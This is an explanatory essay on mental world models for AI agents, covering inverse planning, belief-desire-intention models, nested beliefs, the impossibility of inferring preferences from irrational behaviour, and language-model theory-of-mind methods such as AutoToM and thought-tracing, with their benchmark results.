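# What AI Agents Need in Order to Model Other Minds: Counterfactual Reasoning, Semantic Understanding and Active Interaction

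## Physical and mental world models

A world model is an internal model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state will change, usually given an action. A robot can use one to test a movement before making it, and a driving system can use one to estimate where a nearby car will be in two seconds. Most work on world models concerns physical properties such as the position and motion of objects. But people act on what they believe and want, so a machine that works among people also needs some understanding of their beliefs and wants. Researchers have begun to call a model that represents these a mental world model.

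*Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names three abilities that such a model should have: semantic understanding, active interaction and counterfactual reasoning. Semantic understanding is, roughly, grasping what an action or utterance means to the people involved, beyond its physical form. Active interaction means choosing one's own actions or questions partly to learn about another agent. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. All three sound useful, but whether modelling a mind requires them is harder to answer and depends partly on how the terms are defined.

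### State, transition and observation

The term "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) traces the term to 1990 work by Sutton and by Thrun and colleagues, who used it for a mapping from an agent's current state and action to its next state and reward. An agent can use this mapping to look ahead and choose a good sequence of actions, or to practise inside the model instead of in the real world.

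The term is now used much more broadly than this. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, find no consensus on what a world model is, while Gu (2026), in slides for a Stanford course, equates it with the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning. The definitions still share a core, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) reduces to observation, state and dynamics.

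The state is everything about the environment that bears on what happens next. In noughts and crosses it is the grid and whose turn it is. A transition is the step from one state to the next, and the dynamics are the rules that govern such steps. Researchers write a transition as a probability, because the same action in the same state can turn out differently:

p(next state | state, action)

This reads "the probability of the next state, given the present state and the action". An observation is what reaches the agent's senses. A player of noughts and crosses observes the whole state, but a poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, which are part of the state. Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of the state and must act on its beliefs about the rest.

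### The kitchen scene

Anna puts her mug on the kitchen shelf and goes to the window to take a phone call. While she looks out, her flatmate Ben moves the mug into the cabinet where they keep their biscuits, then shuts the cabinet door. Anna knows that the biscuits are in the cabinet, but not that the mug is now there too. After the call she wants tea, and from the window she cannot see the shelf or the inside of the cabinet.

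| Moment | Where the mug is | What Anna sees | Where Anna believes the mug is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna puts the mug down | Shelf | The mug on the shelf | Shelf |
| Ben moves the mug | Cabinet | The street outside | Shelf |
| Anna sets off to fetch the mug | Cabinet | Neither the shelf nor the inside of the cabinet | Shelf |

The state of a physical world model contains only physical facts, such as objects, positions and forces. It would include the table's second column, which gives the mug's location, but not the last, which gives Anna's belief about it. If a user adds that Anna is about to fetch her mug, the model predicts that she will go to the cabinet, because that is the only location it has for the mug. The state of a mental world model also includes what agents believe, want, intend and feel. Because it includes Anna's belief that the mug is on the shelf, the model correctly predicts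 that she will go there.

The physical model takes an action as input and predicts its result, but it does not predict which action Anna will take. If she opens the cabinet, it correctly predicts a mug in front of her, and if she reaches up to the shelf, it correctly predicts an empty hand. Forecasting her choice requires an additional rule, and a rule that uses only the true positions of objects will wrongly choose the cabinet.

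A better rule would be "people go back to where they last left a thing", which picks the shelf. This is a behaviour rule, a learned link from visible cues to likely actions that does not represent any mental state. It fails if Anna sees Ben's reflection in the window, because she will then walk to the cabinet while the rule still predicts the shelf. But without the reflection the rule gives the right answer, so a right answer in that version does not show that a system represents beliefs.

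The scene also helps to pin down four psychological terms:

- A **belief** is what an agent takes to be true. Anna's belief about the mug is false, and it guides her walk all the same.
- A **preference** is an agent's ranking of outcomes. Anna may prefer tea from her own mug to tea from Ben's, and either of them to biscuits. Much of that ranking may never show in a single action.
- An **intention** is what an agent is committed to bringing about by acting, as distinct from what it merely foresees. Anna intends to fetch the mug. She foresees that the loose floorboard will creak on the way, but she isn't walking in order to make it creak.
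- **Theory of mind** is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. Ben uses it if he expects Anna at the shelf.

The biscuits matter because Anna's actions depend on both her beliefs and her preferences. If she goes straight to the cabinet, she may have noticed Ben and want her mug, or she may have noticed nothing and want a biscuit. Her actions would look the same in both cases.

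### The claim of Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues survey video generation, not theory of mind. They describe a modern video generator as an implicit world model, which carries a hidden state forward in time, combined with a renderer, which turns that state into frames. Early in the survey, they distinguish the physical world model, their subject, from the mental one.

In their account, a physical world model should follow physical laws, ground interaction in knowledge of the world, and plan based on objective dynamics. A mental world model represents an agent's internal states, intentions and preferences. They write that it "should possess abilities such as" counterfactual reasoning, semantic understanding and active interaction, so that it can think and act more like a human being.

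The passage does not define the three abilities, explain why modeling minds requires them, or propose a test for whether a system has them. It credits the distinction between physical and mental world models to a blog post by Xun Huang, *Towards Video World Models* (2025), but cites no source for the three abilities. On the survey's project page, Yue and colleagues repeat the distinction but omit the abilities.

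The wording is also looser than it may look, since "should" is weaker than "must" and "such as" leaves the list open. Interaction appears on both sides of the comparison. A paragraph later, Yue and colleagues list counterfactual reasoning among the tasks that world models in general could support, and their formal definition of the world model includes "agent intents" in the knowledge it holds, along with dynamics and the uses of objects. So the model that the survey calls physical excludes neither counterfactuals nor intentions. The stated purpose is also a problem, because thinking and acting like a human is a different aim from predicting what a human will do. A system could forecast Anna's walk to the shelf very well without being humanlike in any other respect.

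Yue and colleagues suggest that a mental world model may emerge within later generations of physical ones. Current video generators give this conjecture little support, since it is in doubt whether they track even the physical state. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the state inside a generator is implicit, and *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out that most video models work on the sequence of observations directly. In *The Flip Test* (2026), which used 150 pairs of real scenes, a vision-language model that only read the opening frames reached 87.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%, and beat the best video model. The video models improved when the prompt gave away the outcome, so they could largely depict what would happen but failed to infer it from the opening frame. A generator that cannot infer what an object will do gives little reason to expect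 that it represents what a person thinks about that object.

### A model in the head, or a model of other heads

"Mental world model" can mean the model of the world in an agent's own mind, such as Anna's picture of her kitchen, with its shelf, its cabinet and a mug in the wrong place. It can also mean an agent's model of other minds, such as Ben's idea of what Anna believes about the mug.

The older meaning of "mental" is that the model is in the modeler's own head. Psychologists use "mental model" for a person's simplified inner representation of the outside world, and *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) traces the neural-network world models that revived the term in 2018 to the same idea. In this sense, a world model can be mental even if it represents only physical objects.

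The survey's wording could refer to a model of other minds or to the system's own mind. A model that represents "an agent's internal states, intentions, and preferences" sounds like the first, while a "specialized internal cognitive framework" that helps a system to think like a human sounds like the second. Yue and colleagues cite five papers for the term, with titles about reinforcement learning and imitation learning, including continual learning, exploration without rewards and learning from stored images. None of the titles mentions another agent's beliefs, so the papers do not establish that the term refers to other minds. Where the survey discusses subjectivity in technical terms, the partial view belongs to the video generator, which receives only a prompt or a few images, and not to any person in the scene.

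Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) are much clearer in *Embodied AI Agents*, a paper from Meta's AI research group. They begin with the own-head meaning, where they mention counterfactual reasoning as something that people's mental representations of objects and events make possible. They then define a mental world model as an AI agent's representation of the beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions of human users or other AI agents. A longer version of the list adds attention, memory and beliefs about other people's mental states, so the model could include what Ben thinks Anna thinks. One of their examples has the same structure as the kitchen scene. One speaker in a dialogue is wrong about where an object is, another knows the truth, and the model should detect the discrepancy and predict what the mistaken speaker will do.

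*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes a mental model, a person's own representation of external reality, from a mental world model, an engineered model of human mental states. The review later blurs this distinction by associating mental world models with the subjective model an agent learns through its own senses, and physical world models with an objective body of knowledge that belongs to no one agent. Its definitions and equations nevertheless concern the states of other minds.

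Fung and colleagues and Liu and colleagues define a mental world model as an agent's model of what goes on in other agents, which is the relevant meaning for understanding other people. The definition affects what the three abilities involve. If the term meant a model in the agent's own head, Anna could reason counterfactually without considering another mind, for example by thinking that the mug would have broken had she dropped it. When the term means a model of other agents, Ben has to work out where Anna would have gone had she seen him move the mug.

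### The difference in symbols

Liu and colleagues write the physical transition as p(next state | state, physical action), where the state contains only the physical environment. The model has no place for the process by which seeing something leads a person to do something. To make room for it, they divide the state into three parts: the environment E, memory M and observations O. Memory is where they put beliefs and goals. Observations include introspective ones, meaning an agent's observations of its own mental states. Four further relations connect the parts:

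- Looking: p(external observation | act of looking, state)
- Remembering: p(next memory | action, state)
- Introspecting: p(introspective observation | memory, act of introspection)
- Acting: p(action | E, M, O)

The kitchen scene illustrates them in order. Anna sees the mug on the shelf and remembers it there. Ben then moves the mug, which changes E, but Anna is looking at the street and doesn't observe the change, so M stays the same. When she wants tea, she consults her memory, which Liu and colleagues count as a cognitive action. She remembers the mug being on the shelf, so she walks there. The physical transition then determines what happens when she reaches for the mug, and her hand closes on nothing. This gives her a new observation, from which she forms a new belief.

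Liu and colleagues include E in the relation for acting. Taken literally, this would let Anna's choice depend on where the mug really is, even though she has no way of knowing. Their own explanation, that the action depends on memory and observations, is better. In the kitchen scene, the environment must affect Anna's choice only through what she has seen or remembered. A false belief is then a mismatch between M and E, and a model has to store the two separately to represent it.

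The larger state also makes the observer's task harder. Ben can only partly observe Anna, just as she can only partly observe the mug. He can see her turn round and start walking, but he can't see her memory or her introspective observations, so he has to treat them as unknown parts of the state and estimate them from her actions.

Liu and colleagues argue that physical and mental world models both fit one mathematical framework, predictive coding, in which a system predicts its next observation, measures the error and corrects its internal representation. On this account, the system infers the mass of a falling apple and the goal of a walking person by the same kind of step, and the two kinds of model differ in what the state contains.

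### Beliefs in a physical world

Yue and colleagues align the physical world model with mechanistic materialism and the mental one with subjective idealism, which they explain as the view that an agent's will or actions may influence objective events. In philosophy, subjective idealism usually means the much stronger claim that only minds and their contents exist. Any materialist can accept the survey's weaker version, since Anna's decision to have tea influences whether the kettle gets heated.

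This requires nothing beyond physics. Light from the mug reached Anna's eyes and changed the state of her brain, which later moved her legs towards the shelf. A household robot is a less disputable example. If its stored map still has the mug on the shelf, it will drive there because of a false record that consists entirely of electrical charge in a memory chip. The equations of Liu and colleagues already include this route from memory to action and from action to the environment.

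A physical model that tracked every cell in Anna's brain might well predict her walk too, and it would therefore contain her belief, described in terms of those cells. Nobody can build or run such a model, but the entry "Anna believes the mug is on the shelf" is a usable summary of the part of her physical state that matters here.

Without the idealism, the claim about the three abilities has less support than Yue and colleagues suggest. They present the difference in required abilities as one side of a deep philosophical divide. If mental world models differ from physical ones only in having more variables in the state, many of them hidden, then the definition does not imply that new abilities are needed. Ordinary prediction over the larger state might be enough. An argument that the abilities are needed has to show, for each one, what goes wrong in the forecast of Anna when a system lacks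 it.

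## Inferring what an agent believes, wants and intends

Ben can't observe Anna's beliefs or goals directly, so he has to infer them from what she does. Inverse planning is a formal method for doing this. It reverses the usual process of planning an action from beliefs and goals, by starting with the action and working out which beliefs and goals would have made it sensible.

### How inverse planning works

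The method starts from a model of how people act. For each combination of belief and goal, the model gives the probability of each action that the person could take. It assumes that people act roughly sensibly, so that Anna usually does what would serve her goal if her beliefs were true, and occasionally does something else. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

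P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the observer thought each combination was before seeing the action. The term before it is the likelihood, which comes from the model of how people act. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posterior probabilities, the observer multiplies the two terms for every combination and divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1.

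Suppose the kitchen also has a drawer, so Anna has three places to open. Ben thinks she is equally likely to want the mug or the biscuits. He puts the chance that she knows about the move at 0.2, because she may have seen his reflection. He assumes there is a 0.9 probability that she opens the place where she thinks the item she wants is, and a 0.05 probability for each of the other two. Anna opens the cabinet.

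| What Anna wants | Does she know about the move? | Prior | Chance that she opens the cabinet | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | Yes or no | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mug | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Mug | No | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.56, and dividing each one by 0.56 gives the last column. Ben should now think that Anna probably wants a biscuit. He should also raise his estimate of the chance that she knows about the move, from 0.2 to 0.32, because knowing would give her a second reason to open the cabinet.

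The two conclusions depend on each other. If Anna then takes out the mug and leaves the biscuits, Ben can cross out the first row, and the chance that she knew rises to 0.82. If she takes a biscuit instead, the chance goes back to 0.2, because she would have gone to the cabinet for biscuits whether or not she knew.

An observer who ignored beliefs would also do badly at working out what Anna wants. If Ben assumed that she always knows where everything is, he would expect her to go to the cabinet with probability 0.9 under either goal, so he would learn nothing about her goal from seeing her open it. If she went to the shelf, he would have to treat it as a slip, equally likely under either goal. The full calculation, which accounts for her beliefs, gives a 0.94 probability that she wants her mug if she goes to the shelf.

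Researchers usually calculate probabilities like 0.9 and 0.05 with a softmax rule. They give each action an expected value, which is the benefit of reaching the goal minus the effort, and make the action's probability proportional to exp(β × expected value). The agent acts at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. Anna's 0.9 and 0.05 mean that β times the difference in expected value is about 2.9.

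### Comparing inverse planning with human judgment

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in this way by having them watch a dot move through simple mazes. In the first two experiments, each maze had three marked goals. In the first, 16 people rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused partway. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated which goal the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, each maze had one marked goal, and 23 people saw one or more complete paths to it, then predicted which route the same agent would take from a new starting position.

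The study compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple heuristic that uses only the dot's latest movement. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed final goal with possible subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
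| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic almost matched the best model. It is close to a behaviour rule because it goes directly from a visible cue to an answer, and that was enough on most paths. It failed when the latest steps fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. In some mazes, for example, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to goal B, but the dot went round the wall. People then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The heuristic did not take the gap into account and rated the two goals about equally likely.

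The third experiment separates the models much more clearly. Neither the heuristic nor the changing-goal model could predict a route from a new starting point without being extended, and the extended version of each reached only 0.54. The subgoal model could interpret a repeated detour as a deliberate visit to a place along the way, and so predict the same detour next time.

The agents in these mazes could see everything, so they never had a false belief. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used agents who could see only part of their surroundings. In one animation, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look at a parking spot hidden behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he wanted Mexican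 food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck never appears in the scene, so the rule "people want what they move towards" cannot produce this answer.

The 2017 model splits the likelihood into three probabilities: what the agent sees in a situation, what he comes to believe given what he saw and believed before, and what he does given his new belief and his desires. Ben's figure of 0.2 covers the first two probabilities, since it depends on whether Anna could have seen the reflection and would have understood it.

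Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 and −0.02 in a version that assumes the agent always knows the true state of the world. As in the kitchen example, ignoring beliefs makes the estimate of what somebody wants less accurate. A version that assumes walking takes no effort did about as badly, at 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs, because a detour is informative only if the agent would have preferred to avoid it.

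A heuristic based on motion correlated with people's belief judgments at 0.77, about the same as the full model, but at only 0.62 with their desire judgments. Its predictions, which used ten weights fitted to the human ratings, mostly fell into two clusters instead of following the gradations in people's answers. In a second experiment, participants inferred the locations of three hidden food carts by watching someone search for them. The full model correlated with their judgments at 0.91, while the heuristic reached 0.61 with 48 fitted weights. The advantage of representing mental states therefore varied from small to large across judgments, and it grew when the task relied less on simple cues.

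These correlations measure agreement with observers. The moving shapes had no beliefs or desires, so no answer about them could be right or wrong in the way Ben's answer about Anna can be. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the 78 scenarios in the first food-truck experiment because those scenarios did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. The results are good evidence that people assume agents act roughly sensibly when they interpret simple movements, but much weaker evidence that the method would find the real goals of people who plan badly.

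### Preferences, goals and intentions

The table for Anna has a single column for what she wants, which is enough to predict one trip across the kitchen but not her behaviour over a week. If Anna takes a biscuit on Monday and Ben records "wants biscuits" as a permanent fact, he will expect her to take one every time she gets up. If he deletes the goal once she has eaten, what he saw on Monday won't help him predict what she does on Tuesday.

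The 2009 study by Baker and colleagues sketches a solution but does not implement it. In its general scheme, preferences apply across situations, while new goals arise in each situation from those preferences and the circumstances. Ben could then treat Monday's biscuit as modest evidence of Anna's tastes and still expect her to want tea on a cold morning.

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, because intending something involves a commitment that wanting it does not. Anna can want both to make tea and to catch the next bus when she has time for only one, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she intends to make tea, she tends to stick with that decision rather than reconsider it at every step, and she then has further problems to solve, such as where to find a mug and whether there is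 water in the kettle.

Suppose Anna reaches the shelf and finds it empty. If Ben knows only that she likes tea slightly more than biscuits, he might expect her to weigh the options again now that tea takes more effort. If he knows that she has settled on tea, he should expect her to look in the cabinet and the drawer. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but in the second a single intention leads to several actions.

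Computer scientists turned this account into the belief-desire-intention architecture, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalised in the 1990s. A program with this architecture stores its beliefs, desired outcomes and adopted plans separately. On each cycle it updates its beliefs from its observations, considers options compatible with its current plans, and carries out the next step. It reconsiders a plan mainly when the plan has succeeded, has become impossible or no longer serves a purpose. This saves computation, but the program may keep a plan for too long. The architecture was designed to guide a program's own actions, but an observer can use the same three stores to represent someone else's beliefs, desires and plans.

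The maze models include simple versions of these features. The changing-goal model fitted the first experiment best when the chance of a change at each step was low but above zero, which resembles the persistence that Bratman describes. The subgoal model represents a place that the agent visits as part of getting somewhere else. Neither model distinguishes what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Anna's route over the creaking floorboard would look the same whether or not she wanted to make a noise. To tell which was true, an observer would need to know whether she would have taken another route if the board had been silent.

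### Beliefs about beliefs

Ben may also need to know what Anna thinks about him. If she believes he always puts things back, she will look on the shelf first even if she suspects he borrowed the mug. His prediction of where she will look then depends on his belief about her belief.

Goals can refer to other people in the same way. In *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), a model infers whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. The model again infers the goal by assuming that the agent acts approximately rationally, but a helper's goal can't be described without mentioning what the other agent is trying to do. If Ben opens the cabinet and stands aside, an observer who thinks that Anna wants her mug will see this as help, but an observer who has no idea what she wants can't tell that he is helping her.

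The usual formal tool is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. An ordinary POMDP models a single agent acting under partial observability. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines the interactive version so that an agent's belief at one level covers the state of the world, the other agent's goal and the other agent's belief at the level below. At level 0, Anna has a belief about where the mug is. At level 1, Ben has a belief about the mug, Anna's goal and her level-0 belief. At level 2, Anna has a belief about Ben's level-1 belief, and so on. The levels have to stop somewhere, and the food-truck model stops early, with an observer who reasons about an agent that does not reason about anyone else.

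Each further level multiplies the number of combinations by three if each person simply thinks the mug is in one of three places. But people are often unsure, and a graded belief is a set of probabilities. If Anna can divide her confidence among the three places in steps of a tenth, she has 66 possible beliefs. If Ben can divide his confidence among those 66 in the same way, he has about 830 billion possible beliefs about hers. These counts leave out goals and the planning needed for each hypothesis. Finding an optimal plan under partial observability is already intractable in general, as Baker and colleagues note, and their own experiments relied on approximate solutions in very small worlds.

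A practical system therefore has to ignore most of these possibilities. It can consider a few plausible beliefs at each level and stop at the lowest level that explains the behaviour. Ben rarely needs to go beyond what Anna thinks he did with the mug. In a negotiation or poker game he might need another level, because each side gains by anticipating what the other expects.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

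Ben's calculation had a definite answer because he had already assumed how well Anna plans. His 0.9 and 0.05 describe somebody who nearly always heads for what she wants. He could instead assume a contrary Anna, who goes after the biscuits when she wants the mug and after the mug when she wants the biscuits. The same calculation would then give a 0.80 chance that she wants the mug. Both Annas open the cabinet with the same overall probability, 0.56, and their probabilities for the shelf and the drawer also match, so watching her for longer would not tell Ben which assumption is right.

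Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by two things. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each state, and so records what she wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does in every state. All her biases, mistakes and limits belong to the planner. An observer who knows the policy π is looking for a pair that satisfies

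p(R) = π

The observer in this setup knows the person's whole policy π, including what they would do in situations that have never come up, so no further observation can help. Even so, every reward function R fits π, because some planner produces π from R. For example, a planner could ignore R and always output π.

This ambiguity is worse than those that researchers already knew about in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour. Doubling every value in a reward function doesn't change how an ideal agent acts, but it doesn't change the agent's preferences either. Other ambiguities go away if the observer can watch an ideal agent in enough different environments, but more environments do not necessarily help once the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier result to show how badly a machine that tries to serve the person could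 do. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour under which the machine falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

The natural response is Occam's razor. The planner that ignores its input looks contrived, so perhaps an observer should prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three absurd pairs that come out as very simple:

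- Anna wants nothing at all, and her planner always produces the things that she does.
- Anna values exactly the actions that she takes, and her planner picks the most valued action at each moment.
- Anna dislikes exactly the actions that she takes, and her planner picks the most disliked one.

Each of these pairs needs a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than that description. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum length. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. Even if an observer found the correct account of Anna, they could not use simplicity to choose it over the account in which she wants the opposite.

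Favoring simplicity would lead an observer away from the truth, and not merely fail to find it, if the realistic account of Anna is longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. A realistic account has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes such choices but doesn't mark which part of them is a mistake, so the observer has to add that information. What people count as a mistake also varies between cultures and sometimes from one day to the next.

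The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the shortest. The argument covers languages that can express basic operations briefly. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Even if the conjecture about realistic accounts is wrong, the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity alone can't determine what Anna wants.

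This ambiguity does limited harm to a mental world model that only forecasts behaviour. All the pairs that fit a complete policy predict the same actions, so if Ben knew Anna's complete policy, he could forecast her walk without choosing among them. But nobody observes a complete policy. Ben has seen Anna on a few evenings in one kitchen and has to guess what she will do in another. Assuming that she wants her mug and plans sensibly gives him a prediction there, whereas a list of her past movements doesn't. The choice of pair matters even more if he wants to help her, because he must decide whether to hand her the mug or the biscuits.

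### Assumptions and other kinds of evidence

Most replies to the problem add an assumption about how people make mistakes. One such assumption, the softmax rule, is that people make random mistakes and make worse mistakes less often. This rules out the contrary Anna, but it can also lead an observer to mistake habits for preferences. If Anna walks to the shelf every evening because the mug used to be there, an observer who allows only for random mistakes and true beliefs will conclude that she likes something on the shelf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated errors of this sort can lead to wrong inferences.

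Evans and colleagues respond by modelling particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, which they estimate together with the person's preferences. This works for biases the researchers thought to include. Others start with a planner that is close to noisily rational and let it adapt to the data, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try. A more ambitious proposal treats apparent biases as sensible ways of saving time and mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can carry this out in practice, and they reject its assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

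Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that preferences are unknowable. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include views about what counts as acting reasonably. The maze and food-truck experiments show a few that people use in simple settings, for example that agents avoid unnecessary effort and that goals tend to last.

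Another reply is to look for evidence besides behaviour. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She might trust the odds and want to win the money. Or she might take his confidence as a sign of strong cards and want him to win so that he feels flattered. Either goal would explain the call, even though they are opposites.

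If Alice were a computer program, her code could show what she believes and wants. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But the observer would need to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it. A brain has no such labels, so the observer must first work out what its internal states represent. Ben could also ask Anna what she is looking for, but he would have to assume that she understands the question and answers honestly.

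All the replies require the observer to assume something, though some require more than others. In everyday cases this seems less alarming than the theorem suggests. Ben has excellent reasons to dismiss the contrary Anna, including what he knows about himself and other people. Cases are difficult when sensible observers disagree about whether someone is making a mistake, as when Anna keeps eating biscuits after saying she wants to stop.

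### Language models that propose hypotheses

Inverse planning is also difficult in practice because somebody has to list the possible beliefs and goals. The researchers in the hidden-cart experiment could write down all 24 possible arrangements of the carts, but no such list exists for an ordinary conversation. Recent systems use a large language model to write a short list for the case at hand, then weigh its suggestions using a version of Bayes' rule.

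AutoToM, built by Zhang and colleagues, takes a story and a question about somebody's mental state. A language model extracts the states, actions and utterances from the story and proposes which hidden variables matter, such as a goal or a belief. It then proposes a few possible values for each variable, and AutoToM discards the very unlikely ones. The language model estimates the probabilities, including how likely the person's action would be under each belief and goal, and AutoToM combines them into a posterior.

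If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM changes the model. It can add a variable or include an earlier moment of the story. It compares models by a score:

U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer has probability 1. |M| is the number of hidden variables, and α sets the penalty for each. In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model left out her action and gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh. Its score was −0.733, just below the required −0.693, so AutoToM added her action and her goal. A person who wants to make a beautiful bouquet and starts arranging these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

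Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. AutoToM made all its estimates with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so comparing it with GPT-4o alone indicates what the added structure contributes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | What it adds | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with a hand-specified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
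| ToMi | Short false-belief stories | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | More varied stories | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA | Video and long descriptions of household activity | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | Several people, with video and text | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

The gain is largest on MMToM-QA, where the system has to follow a person through a long search. AutoToM's lowest score is on nested beliefs, although these question sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of nesting. Choosing the variables automatically scored less than two points lower on average than having people specify them. But SymbolicToM, an earlier method designed for false-belief stories, reached 98.6% on ToMi, so a general method is not always the best one for a narrow task.

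Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. When it considered every moment of the story instead of selecting the relevant ones, it used more computation and became less accurate. Always using the full set of POMDP variables worked well on MMToM-QA but poorly elsewhere. Keeping the unlikely hypotheses left accuracy about the same but used 53% more text.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser method called thought-tracing. It keeps four guesses about a person's thoughts, written as ordinary sentences, and updates them as the story proceeds. After each action, a language model rates how likely the action would be under each guess, on a six-option scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". When a few guesses carry nearly all the weight, the method drops weak guesses and copies strong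 ones. If the guesses become too similar, it paraphrases them. Finally, it adds a summary of the person's thoughts to each step of the story, and the language model uses these notes to answer questions.

On a reworded version of ToMi, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5% to 76.0%. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before answering, raised it to 67.0%. On FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, Kim and colleagues counted a conversation as correct only if the model answered every question about it correctly. GPT-4o alone got 11.1% of conversations correct, compared with 40.7% with chain-of-thought and 54.7% with both chain-of-thought and thought-tracing.

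The results in the paper's table are more mixed than its claim that thought-tracing improves every model on every benchmark and outperforms reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of steps. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o with both thought-tracing and chain-of-thought scored 69.0%, while the versions of OpenAI's o1 scored between 70.4% and 76.5%. Llama 3.3 dropped from 47.0% to 44.0% on the same questions when it used thought-tracing without chain-of-thought. GPT-4o's improvement with both methods was mostly on questions about what the person believed, where its score rose from 74.5% to 93.1%. On questions about the person's goal, its score rose only from 39.8% to 42.9%.

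The reasoning models also showed a weakness on the reworded ToMi questions. At its highest effort setting, o1 answered 97.0% of questions correctly when the character had a false belief and 49.0% when the character's belief was true. A system that assumed every character was mistaken would show the same kind of imbalance. GPT-4o with thought-tracing was more even but still far from reliable, scoring 84.5% on false beliefs and 67.5% on true ones.

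Part of the gap between language models and these methods may come from faulty questions. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 82.4% on BigToM. Kim and colleagues had people re-annotate 600 BigToM scenarios, kept the 249 on which more than 90% of the annotators agreed, and measured GPT-4o at 98.0% on those, which leaves almost no room for a better method to improve the score. All the language models in both papers are also several generations old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of what inverse planning would add to a current model.

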